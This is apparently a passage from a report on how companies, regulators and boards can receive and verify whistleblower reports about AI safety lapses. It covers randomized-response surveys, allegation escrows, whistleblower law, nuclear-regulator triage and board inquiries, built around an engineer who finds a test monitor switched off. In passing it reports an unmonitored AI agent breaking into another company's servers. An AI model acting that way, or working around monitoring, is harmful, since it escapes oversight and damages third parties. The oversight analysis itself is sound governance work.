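A survey can provide the same kind of cover. In hard garbling, the survey system changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes" and never changes a "yes". Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen a required safety test skipped, and 100 of them (10%) truthfully answer "yes". The system changes 20% of the 900 "no" answers, or 180, to "yes", so it records 280 "yes" answers (28%).

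The company can still work out the true rate, because it knows how many answers the system switches:

true rate = (recorded rate − switching rate) ÷ (1 − switching rate)

Here that is (28% − 20%) ÷ 80%, or 10%. But only 100 of the 280 recorded "yes" answers are genuine, so a manager who obtained the file and believed the "yes" beside someone's name would have a 36% chance of being right. The formula recovers the share of people who meant to answer "yes", which equals the share who saw skipped tests only if everyone answers honestly.

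Here too, the reporter's cover depends on how much more often the system records "yes" for a genuine "yes" than for a genuine "no". It records "yes" for every genuine "yes" and for 20% of genuine "no" answers, a ratio of 5. If the randomness enters when the answer is recorded, the organisation can follow up every recorded "yes". Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest using this method to avoid the embarrassment of ignoring complaints.

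In an older method, the person answering rolls a die in private and says "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Frightened people tend to say "no" anyway, and once enough of them do, a "yes" is incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because the system switches some answers itself, but employees have to trust that it does.

### The garment-factory experiment

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested hard garbling at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers phoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to hard garbling with a 20% switching rate. They surveyed 2,245 workers and analysed 2,143, after dropping one underage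 worker and all the interviews by an interviewer who hadn't followed the procedure.

| Type of harassment | Reported in the control group | Relative increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The control group got direct questions, including some that identified their team, and no extra small talk. Each increase is between four and five percentage points, though the relative increases differ widely. These figures are already corrected for the switched answers, so they represent more people choosing to say "yes". Neither starting with friendly conversation nor leaving out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor had a clear effect on its own.

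Confusion about the procedure doesn't explain the result. About 9% of the workers in the hard-garbling group got at least one question about it wrong, but the increases stayed at 3.6 points or more when the researchers counted those workers as answering "no". It is harder to rule out that the script simply reassured workers by telling them it was "safe to report an issue". But when interviewers later asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, the hard-garbling group was no more likely to answer "yes", which suggests that the specific protection mattered.

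The researchers couldn't check whether a report was true. They assumed that nobody falsely claimed harassment, which is plausible where victims face heavy stigma but less plausible where a report could damage a rival. No supervisor faced consequences, because the company received only totals. So the experiment shows that cover gets more people to report, but it doesn't test what happens when an organisation acts on noisy reports.

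Any such action has to be justifiable on weak evidence. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, suggests responding to a recorded "yes" with training or a more thorough yearly review, and says that firing a manager would need further investigation. A similar response at an AI company might be to look through a team's test records.

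### When adding up accusations makes them worthless

Organisations often wait for several accusations before they act. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show how this can backfire. Suppose a board thinks it is 80% likely that an executive suppressed one safety test, and separately 80% likely that he suppressed another. If the board requires 90% certainty about a particular offence, it clears him. If it requires 90% certainty only that he committed at least one of the two, it dismisses him, because that probability is 96%. The second rule changes how everyone behaves, even though it seems sensible.

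In their model, one person has two opportunities to offend, and a different witness sees each. The penalty is large compared with the gain from offending, and accusing him harms a witness more if he is cleared than if he is convicted. Some witnesses also have private reasons to want him convicted or cleared.

Under the "at least one" rule, conviction requires both accusations. If one were enough, two would make conviction certain, and the risk would deter the potential offender completely, leaving no reason to believe the accusations. Because both are needed, a second offence adds more to his risk than the first did, so he commits at most one. A witness who saw an offence can therefore infer that the other witness saw none. She is less likely to speak up because she expects that he will be cleared and that she will suffer for accusing him. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to expect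 the other to accuse him, which makes a false accusation safer.

As the gain from offending becomes very small relative to the penalty, witnesses who saw nothing become almost as likely to make an accusation as those who saw an offence, so an accusation's likelihood ratio approaches 1. Judging each offence separately keeps accusations informative, because an offender who has committed one offence no longer has a reason to avoid a second. Accusations are especially informative if few people are inclined to lie.

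This theoretical result has a narrow scope. Pei and Strulovici don't model several witnesses to one event, so their result gives no reason to discount reports from two engineers who both saw the same monitor switched off. It applies more naturally to a board that adds up weak complaints about unrelated incidents, each with one witness, before imposing a career-ending penalty. If the witnesses can talk beforehand, they are less afraid of accusing alone, but two matching accusations are then weaker evidence.

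### Escrows that wait for a second report

Another way to protect the first person to report is to hold the report back until somebody else makes a similar one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a victim or witness deposit an allegation with a trusted third party, who forwards it only after receiving an agreed number of others against the same person, so that no depositor has to face the accused alone. Depositors don't know whether anyone else has reported, so a second allegation is unlikely to copy the first, and matching details are strong evidence unless the depositors colluded.

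The weakness is that some reports never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated harassment complaints at a university, using guesses about behaviour that they gathered informally from professors and students. They set the escrow to release reports once it had two:

| Number of victims | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow | Deposits that never find a match |
|---|---|---|---|
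| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

When there is only one victim, the escrow does slight harm, because a few people who would have complained openly instead deposit a report that nobody will read. Ayres and Unkovic conclude that escrows work best when people are under-reporting and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. They also propose letting depositors pursue a complaint alone at any time.

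In the factory experiment, when at least one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second worker also did was only 8%. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. The survey reached only some of each team, so the true figures may be higher, but a rule requiring two accusers would probably have missed most cases.

An escrow can match harassment reports by the name of the accused, but matching AI safety reports would be harder, because two engineers may describe one faulty safeguard in different terms or blame different people for it. Waiting for a match may also be dangerous if the fault is in a model already in use. And whoever runs the escrow holds a list of people with accusations to make. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, a 2018 paper, recommends dividing the job among several independent parties, so that nobody can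 obtain the reports by coercing or attacking just one.

### Small teams

If only five engineers could know that a monitor was off during a test, an anonymous report would give its author little protection. The company could also punish all five, for example by breaking up the team. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as fairly tight-knit, so a reputation for reporting may follow an engineer to the next job.

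Hard garbling offers little help at this scale. In a team of ten where nobody has anything to report, switching 20% of "no" answers to "yes" at random will produce three or more "yes" answers about 32% of the time. If one person has a genuine report, that rises to 56%. Three or more "yes" answers are less than twice as likely when there is a genuine report as when there isn't.

The company could make the count more precise by switching exactly two of the ten answers, chosen in advance. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this in the factories. But a third "yes" would then prove that somebody had reported, and a manager who knew which team members had access to the relevant information might guess who it was. A company-wide survey with a broad question, such as whether staff have seen required tests skipped, avoids this problem but can't show what happened in a particular test.

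Routine inspection carries over best, because it can protect even a sole witness. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's basic model has only one monitor, who is protected by inspections that would have happened anyway. With a ratio of 3, the manager's initial 10% suspicion rises only to 25%, even if just one engineer could have complained. If he suspects five engineers equally, his suspicion of each is 5%.

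This protection disappears if the inspectors' questions reveal the complaint. Suppose inspectors ask for the logs of one obscure test 60% of the time after a complaint about it, and 0.1% of the time otherwise. That request is then 600 times as likely after a complaint as without one, however often they visit. To protect the engineer, inspectors need to collect the same broad set of records on every visit, such as all test logs for the past quarter, and look for the disputed test after they have left.

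## How regulators receive and sort confidential reports

Suppose an engineer at a Californian AI company discovers that nobody is monitoring a new model during its tests. She tells her managers, they do nothing, and she decides to go to a public authority. Her report can only work if the law lets her hand over the evidence without losing her job, and if the authority can understand the evidence and act on it. So far, lawmakers have done more to protect people like her than to equip the authorities that receive their reports.

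### Handing over trade secrets

Test logs and monitoring settings are usually trade secrets, and an employee who wrongfully discloses them can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses them in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the immunity doesn't cover an employee who thinks the tests are dangerous but legal. She could leave the secret details out of her report, but then the authority would have little to check.

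SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, narrows the gap by giving companies more legal duties. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it bars them from misleading the public about those risks. If the company's framework commits it to monitoring its tests, the engineer can report a suspected violation and bring the logs. If it doesn't, SB 53 may still protect her job, but she can't count on immunity from a trade-secret claim.

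The federal immunity mentions only American officials, so it seems not to protect her if she sends the logs to the EU's AI Office. That office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. EU law treats such a disclosure as lawful if she had reasonable grounds to think it necessary to reveal a breach, but an American court wouldn't have to follow EU law.

Nondisclosure agreements are a separate obstacle. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but few employees want to test this in court. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts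 to block the reports that the law protects, and a proposed federal law would do the same.

### Whom the laws protect, and for what

| Law | Whom it protects | What the reporter must reasonably believe | Outside recipients | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | All employees for breaches of law; "covered" safety staff for other dangers | The company broke the law, or a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger | Attorney General, federal authorities | In force |
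| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Employees, former employees and contractors | The employer broke the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | The information is true and concerns a breach of EU law | AI Office, national authorities | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
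| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Proposed |

All four use some version of a reasonable-belief test. Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that a belief passes if a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold it in the same circumstances. The engineer can therefore keep her protection even if she is wrong. If she missed a second monitor because nobody had told her about it, her belief was still reasonable.

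SB 53 sets stricter conditions for the engineer's report if the company has broken no rule. She must then be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean a large share of the staff or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. She must also have reasonable cause to believe in a danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An unmonitored agent that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging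 Face, fits the cyberattack description. But the engineer would need grounds to foresee more than $1 billion in damage from one break-in, which is very hard to estimate in advance.

New York's law sets no minimum number of victims. Employees are usually expected to try telling their employer first, except in cases such as imminent danger. The law is of limited use to this engineer, since most people who build frontier models work in California.

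The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including relatives who might suffer retaliation. It covers only breaches of EU law. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be in breach. The Commission opened a dedicated reporting channel for the AI Act in November 2025, and legal protection for people who report breaches of the Act followed on 2 August 2026. That protection works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract would struggle to use it.

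The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would protect reports of any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete those words. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic measure as a defence. This is a little too pessimistic, because the bill also protects information about conduct that the whistleblower "reasonably believes" to be such a failure, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. Still, no federal whistleblower law has used the phrase before, and lawyers couldn't confidently tell a client what it means.

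Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill leaves out people who evaluate a company's models but work for somebody else. For example, METR's staff investigated the Hugging Face incident but don't work for OpenAI. If OpenAI punished one of them for a report, perhaps by having them taken off the work, the bill probably wouldn't help.

The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025, the last action that the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists. In June 2026 its sponsors offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In early November industry groups were still lobbying for unrelated additions (DiMolfetta,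 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If Congress has passed neither the original bill nor the amendment by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, the sponsors will have to introduce the text again.

Other federal proposals could weaken the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft, the Great American AI Act, that combines whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties, Californian employees could no longer report breaches of them, even if Congress kept the law's whistleblower section.

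### Why California chose a narrow law

Critics of SB 53 object mainly to what it leaves out. It doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to probe models for weaknesses. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls below the casualty threshold, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths might too if they came from separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human tells the model to carry out doesn't count, however large. An earlier draft protected contractors but set a higher casualty threshold of 100. Winshell (2025) stresses the loss of contractor protection in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

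The penalty for retaliation is another weak point. California can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer under SB 53. But the engineer can also sue for damages, and if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

Supporters of a narrow law worry that protecting every disclosure about an advanced model would enable theft. LawAI's guide argues that a company could then obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could also help other people reproduce them. A law limited to safety staff should also produce better-informed reports. SB 53's narrow drafting helped it politically, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a broader AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024,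 approved of it.

Concern about theft is a good reason to limit who receives a report, and SB 53 does this by protecting disclosures to officials and to colleagues who can fix the problem, but not to the press. That concern is a poor reason for the casualty threshold, because a report to the Attorney General about a danger to 40 people reveals no more secrets than one about a danger to 60. The argument about expertise is sounder, but it doesn't justify excluding contractors whose job is to test models.

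### What the authority can do with a report

Many critics say that these laws protect people on paper but give little power to the bodies that receive their reports, which in California is true for only some claims. If the engineer reports that the company broke its own published framework, the Attorney General can investigate and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If she reports a danger that breaks no rule, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that companies must file, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 may therefore protect the engineer when she reports a danger, even if the official she tells has no power to demand the logs.

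Even where the Attorney General has the power, her staff may not be able to understand the evidence. LawAI calls for the receiving agencies to have specialist AI expertise, either on staff or on call, as do Ganz and Koch. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't require the state to keep outside reports confidential. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of the reports she reviews, which should at least show whether employees are using the channel.

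Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would decide whether an employer had retaliated against an employee, who could go to court if the decision took longer than 180 days. The bill would not require anyone to investigate the danger itself or give anyone new power to do so. A separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a Commerce Department official in charge of AI security and have licensed outside organisations assess the biggest developers. It has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

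The EU does much better at sending reports to a body that can act on them. The AI Office receives the reports, employs technical staff, and since August 2026 has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that the AI Office has no authority over missing monitors in an internal test. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about monitoring were talking about this kind of testing.

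### How the nuclear regulator sorts allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and users of radioactive material, has handled insiders' safety reports for decades. It calls them allegations, which its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines as claims of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". This is a lower standard than the reasonable belief that the AI laws require. A person may need reasonable cause to win a retaliation case, but the NRC can inspect the plant without first deciding whether they had it.

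It handles an allegation in roughly this order:

1. **Intake.** Staff record each concern separately and ask for missing details. The NRC then writes to the reporter, normally within about a month, setting out the concerns as it understood them.
2. **Review board.** A panel of managers, with technical, legal and investigative advice, meets to decide what to do. It usually meets within a month, and sooner if the danger is urgent.
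3. **Safety ranking.** The board considers how serious each concern would be if it were true, and how quickly somebody needs to act.
4. **Assignment.** The board can send inspectors, open an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing, pass the matter to another agency, or ask the licensee (the company that runs the plant) to look into it and report back.
5. **Reply.** The NRC tells the reporter what it checked and whether it substantiated each concern.

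The letter at the intake stage takes little effort and guards against a claim growing stronger as agencies pass it along, which may have happened to Curveball's story. If the engineer said that one monitor was off and an official wrote down that the company had no monitoring, she can correct the record before anybody acts on it.

Triage means ranking reports before investigating them, and the most believable report shouldn't always come first. Suppose an AI regulator has one team and two reports. The first report, which has a 20% chance of being true, says a safeguard is missing from a test that is still running. If true, each week of delay would add 5 units of expected harm. The second, which has a 70% chance of being true, says an old document contains a false statement. If true, each week of delay would add half a unit. Accounting for these probabilities, waiting a week adds an average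 of 1 unit of harm for the first report and 0.35 for the second, so the team should start with the first, even though it is less likely to be true.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 and 268 in 2023, most containing one to three concerns. Over five years it substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel plants and hospitals. In 2024 the rates were 18% and 39%, with some cases still open.

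The reactor rate is half the 44% that the median corporate hotline reported, but nuclear workers aren't necessarily less reliable. NAVEX's generous way of counting may explain part of the gap, and the reports also cover different subjects. The largest category of NRC concerns in 2024 was discrimination, meaning retaliation for raising a safety concern. By the end of April 2025, the agency hadn't substantiated any of that year's discrimination cases, and most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among the closed cases that had met the basic criteria, 83% ended because the worker withdrew the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion.

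An AI regulator with no record of its own could start from a rough expectation that a report it knows nothing else about has about a one in five chance of being substantiated. Like the hotline figures, this rate already accounts for the fact that someone made a report. It is well above the 2% to 10% thresholds for opening an inquiry in the earlier worked example, so an agency may be making good use of its time even if it fails to substantiate four reports out of five.

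The NRC also looks for sudden rises in allegations at a single plant. Allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from four in 2023 to 21 in 2024, and those about Quad Cities in Illinois rose from three to 11, according to NRC figures by site. Workers who trust their managers tend to raise problems inside the plant, so a surge of reports to the regulator may be a sign that they have lost that trust. At Saint Lucie, the NRC confirmed that staff in the operations department were afraid to raise concerns. A surge is a good reason to visit a site, but it doesn't predict what the NRC will find there. Between January 2022 and June 2026, NRC records show nine substantiated allegations that led to regulatory action at Saint Lucie and one at Quad Cities.

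### Sending an allegation back to the company

The NRC often asks the licensee to investigate an allegation about itself. The licensee knows the plant, holds the records, and can fix a fault much faster than the NRC can order a repair. Inspectors are also scarce, and if the NRC investigated every minor concern itself, it would take longer to reach the serious ones.

The request puts the engineer at risk because the company can infer from it that somebody has probably complained. Routine inspections would help hide her complaint, but a letter about one monitor on one test does not, and leaving out her name hardly helps if few people knew about the monitor. The letter also gives a dishonest manager time to alter records or agree on a story with others.

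The NRC generally avoids referring an allegation to the licensee if doing so could identify the reporter or compromise an investigation, or if the referral would go to the managers the allegation is about. It also considers the reporter's objections, although an urgent danger can outweigh them. When the licensee responds, NRC staff judge whether the people who investigated were independent and competent, and may check some of the work themselves.

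Those checks matter because a denial from the accused company is weak evidence. Suppose a concern has a 22% chance of being true. Suppose also that the company would report "no problem" 95% of the time if there were none, and 60% of the time if there were one, because of bias or a poor search. Its denial would lower the probability only to about 15%. If an independent inspector would also report "no problem" 95% of the time when there were none, but would miss only 20% of real problems, the inspector's "no problem" would lower the probability to about 6%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator shouldn't close a serious case on the company's word.

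Unlike any AI regulator, the NRC has resident inspectors who work at the reactors every day, so one of them can look at a valve on an ordinary round without anybody asking why. An AI regulator that turned up to see one set of logs would attract attention. If it has to write to the company, it could first order the company to preserve all test records, then request several months of raw logs from every team. This is more work for the company than a narrow request, but it protects the engineer who made the report and gives the regulator better evidence than the company's own summary.

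### Getting advice before reporting

Much of this is easier if the engineer gets advice before she reports anything. A lawyer is the safest person to start with, because the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures made to a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation, and her conversations with the lawyer are normally privileged. The lawyer can work out whether her concern amounts to a breach of law, which determines how she is protected and what she may hand over. The immunity also covers indirect disclosure, so the lawyer can deliver the report without naming her.

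Lawyers can sometimes find a regulator that already has the power to act. When OpenAI's exit agreements became public in 2024, there was no AI regulator to complain to, so employees' lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, arguing that the agreements broke its rules. The Commission could decide this without knowing anything about AI safety.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, helps insiders find lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for legal defence. It also campaigns for stronger laws, and Koch co-wrote several of the criticisms above, so those criticisms are likely to favour whistleblowers. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The engineer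 might ask whether it is normal to run tests without live monitoring on an agent that can break into computers, and what could go wrong. She wouldn't have to name the company or the model, or describe how the agent works.

If the experts answer that the practice is common and harmless, she may drop a concern that would have wasted a regulator's time. If they are alarmed, their reply is evidence that someone with similar expertise would share her belief, which is what the reasonable-belief test requires. But they can judge only the situation she describes, so their alarm doesn't make it more likely that the monitor was off, and a regulator shouldn't count it as a second report. She also has to word the question carefully, because few companies test such agents and an unusual detail could let an expert guess which one she works for.

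Advisers can also improve the report by getting her to separate what she saw from what colleagues told her, and to list the dates, test runs and systems an investigator should check. They should warn her not to copy files she has no right to take, since that could give the company a genuine reason to dismiss her. A precise description of where the logs are may be enough for an authority with the power to demand them.

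Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nothing will happen. Beri and Baker's cases suggest that fear of retaliation matters about as much, but an authority can address the first concern fairly easily by replying on time. The EU directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for California's Attorney General.

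## How a company's board can test a claim about its own company

The engineer in the last section told her managers about the unmonitored tests before she went to a regulator. If her report had reached the board, the directors could probably have settled the facts within days. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, lets each director inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But directors depend on managers for most of what they know about the company, and executives who skipped the monitoring can also leave that fact out of the board papers.

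### What has to reach the directors

SB 53 gives staff a way to raise safety concerns with the board without going through those executives. The section it added to California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a large developer to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered safety staff can anonymously report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

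LawAI considers the quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature, because it shows directors both what worries staff and how managers respond. But directors could wait almost three months to see a report filed just after an update, and the tests may be over by then. Excluding an accused executive doesn't stop colleagues from telling them about the report. LawAI also points out that the law doesn't define "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers could run the channel, and that nothing explicitly bars the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the same section protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she reported an honest hunch and her managers identified and punished her, she could therefore have no claim under that section.

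OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into two kinds. For alleged misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For an "AI safety concern", the compliance team consults subject experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy lists weak monitoring as an example of a safety concern, so the engineer's report would probably go to the compliance team unless she alleged that somebody had deliberately broken a rule.

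That review aims to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about risk, but it works badly for a claim that executives knowingly skipped a safeguard, because reviewers could take the executives' involvement as a sign that the right people had decided. The two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring and were told that the tests had to move fast. They could have received the same answer from this review.

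AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. According to AIWI, the policy still lacks monthly updates to reporters, quarterly reports to directors, a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and any right of appeal. OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down. In January 2026, when AIWI made its assessment, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy.

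Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, commits the company to giving directors quarterly updates on reports that it has broken the policy, "whether substantiated or not". Staff can choose who receives a report, and if it concerns the executive responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must be a director. However, Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly only if a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. An alarming claim that nobody has yet checked could therefore wait for the next quarterly update. This channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy, as AIWI noted when Anthropic published its rules for such reports.

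Few developers have promised much independent checking. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who check a company's controls and usually report to its board. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

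### The duty to monitor

Directors who never ask about safety take a legal risk, though a fairly small one. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later rulings, directors break this duty if they make no such attempt, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades most of these suits failed at an early stage.

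*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was more favorable to shareholders. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had to follow food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither fact showed an effort by the board itself to monitor the company's most central risk, and it let the suit proceed.

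The *Boeing* case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no system for bringing employees' safety complaints to directors. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until nearly a month after it, and attendance was optional. The Court of Chancery found that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: the directors had built no proper reporting system and had then ignored the first crash as a warning.

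The rulings decided only that the suits could continue, and neither court found the directors liable. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The cases still suggest that a court would ask an AI company's board whether safety reports reached the directors regularly and what they did when one alarmed them.

If the board receives the engineer's claim, it has to respond in good faith, which at the least means finding out whether the claim might be true and following up until somebody has answered it. It doesn't have to believe her, stop the tests, hire an outside law firm or reach the right answer. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on officers and experts, but a board that asked only the accused manager would have a harder time defending itself.

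The duty is clearest when a claim involves lawbreaking. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors responsible for lawful business risks that turn out badly. A claim that the tests violate the company's published framework, which SB 53 makes binding, therefore puts more legal pressure on the board than a claim that the tests are legal but dangerous. The engineer can't enforce the duty herself. Shareholders enforce it by suing on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company.

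### Running the inquiry

The board should first secure the records, before anyone accused learns of the inquiry. It should suspend automatic deletion and copy the test logs, monitor settings, internal messages and the exact version of the model that ran. It should also preserve work messages on personal phones, including any set to disappear. To protect the engineer, it should preserve several months of test records from every team.

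Next, the board has to take control of the inquiry away from anyone the engineer accuses. Those people shouldn't choose the investigators, set its budget, see drafts or decide the engineer's pay. The board doesn't need to suspend them, which would treat the claim as proved. If she accuses the chief executive, the board can appoint a committee of directors who had no part in the disputed decision and have no close ties to those who did.

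The committee should hire its own lawyers rather than use the firm that usually advises management, because that firm has an interest in keeping management as a client. It also needs people who can read the logs. Company engineers know the systems, but their careers depend on managers, so they are less independent than outsiders, who need time to learn the systems. As a practical compromise, an outside expert can choose the records and watch a company engineer retrieve them. Evaluators already working inside the company may be even quicker, and could bring a finding to the board themselves.

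Investigators should usually interview the engineer first, because she can tell them where to look. They should then interview the people who ran the tests, and finally the managers, whom they can by then ask about particular documents. They should interview people separately, before witnesses can compare memories. The lawyers also need to explain that they represent the company and that the company may later disclose what a witness says.

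An expert then has to test the claim against the company's systems. If the engineer named a particular run, the expert can check whether a monitor was attached and whether a second one was covering the same activity. To learn how widespread the problem is, the expert should pick other runs at random, because even a large sample may prove little if managers pick the runs. If 20% of runs had no monitor, a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% had none, the same sample would have a 33% chance, and the expert would need about 150 runs to raise that to 95%. The expert should also test the monitor on bad behaviour it ought to catch.

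The committee should report separately on whether the monitor was off, whether that broke a rule, who knew, and what the company should do about it. Sometimes the board should act before the inquiry ends. For example, if the tests are still running, switching on a monitor takes little effort and harms nobody even if the claim is false.

Directors who disagree with the decision should have their reasons recorded in the minutes. A later board, or a regulator, may read a unanimous decision very differently from one in which the only director with technical expertise voted against it. Minutes also matter in court, where shareholders in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases relied heavily on what the boards' records left out. Delaware changed its law in 2025, and formal board records are now most of what shareholders can demand before they sue.

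### Why the findings may stay secret

If lawyers run the inquiry to advise the board, legal privilege will probably cover their advice and their notes of interviews. Privilege helps the inquiry because witnesses and directors can speak more freely, but it also lets the company withhold those documents from people who sue it, including a whistleblower who alleges retaliation. AIWI criticised OpenAI's policy for giving no assurance that the company wouldn't use privilege this way.

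Privilege also discourages a board from publishing what it learned. Disclosing part of a privileged report can sometimes require a company to disclose related material, which may help people suing it over the same events. A board can therefore have an honest reason to publish only a few paragraphs, but a board with something to hide can give the same reason.

Publishing a detailed report doesn't always waive privilege. In 2014, General Motors released a report of more than 300 pages by outside lawyers on its failure to recall cars with faulty ignition switches. A federal court later ruled that the lawyers' interview notes were still protected. A board that expects to publish can make it easier to keep privilege by planning from the start for a factual report, with trade secrets and dangerous detail removed, and a separate memo of legal advice that stays private.

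### The removal of Sam Altman and the WilmerHale review

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back under a mostly new board.

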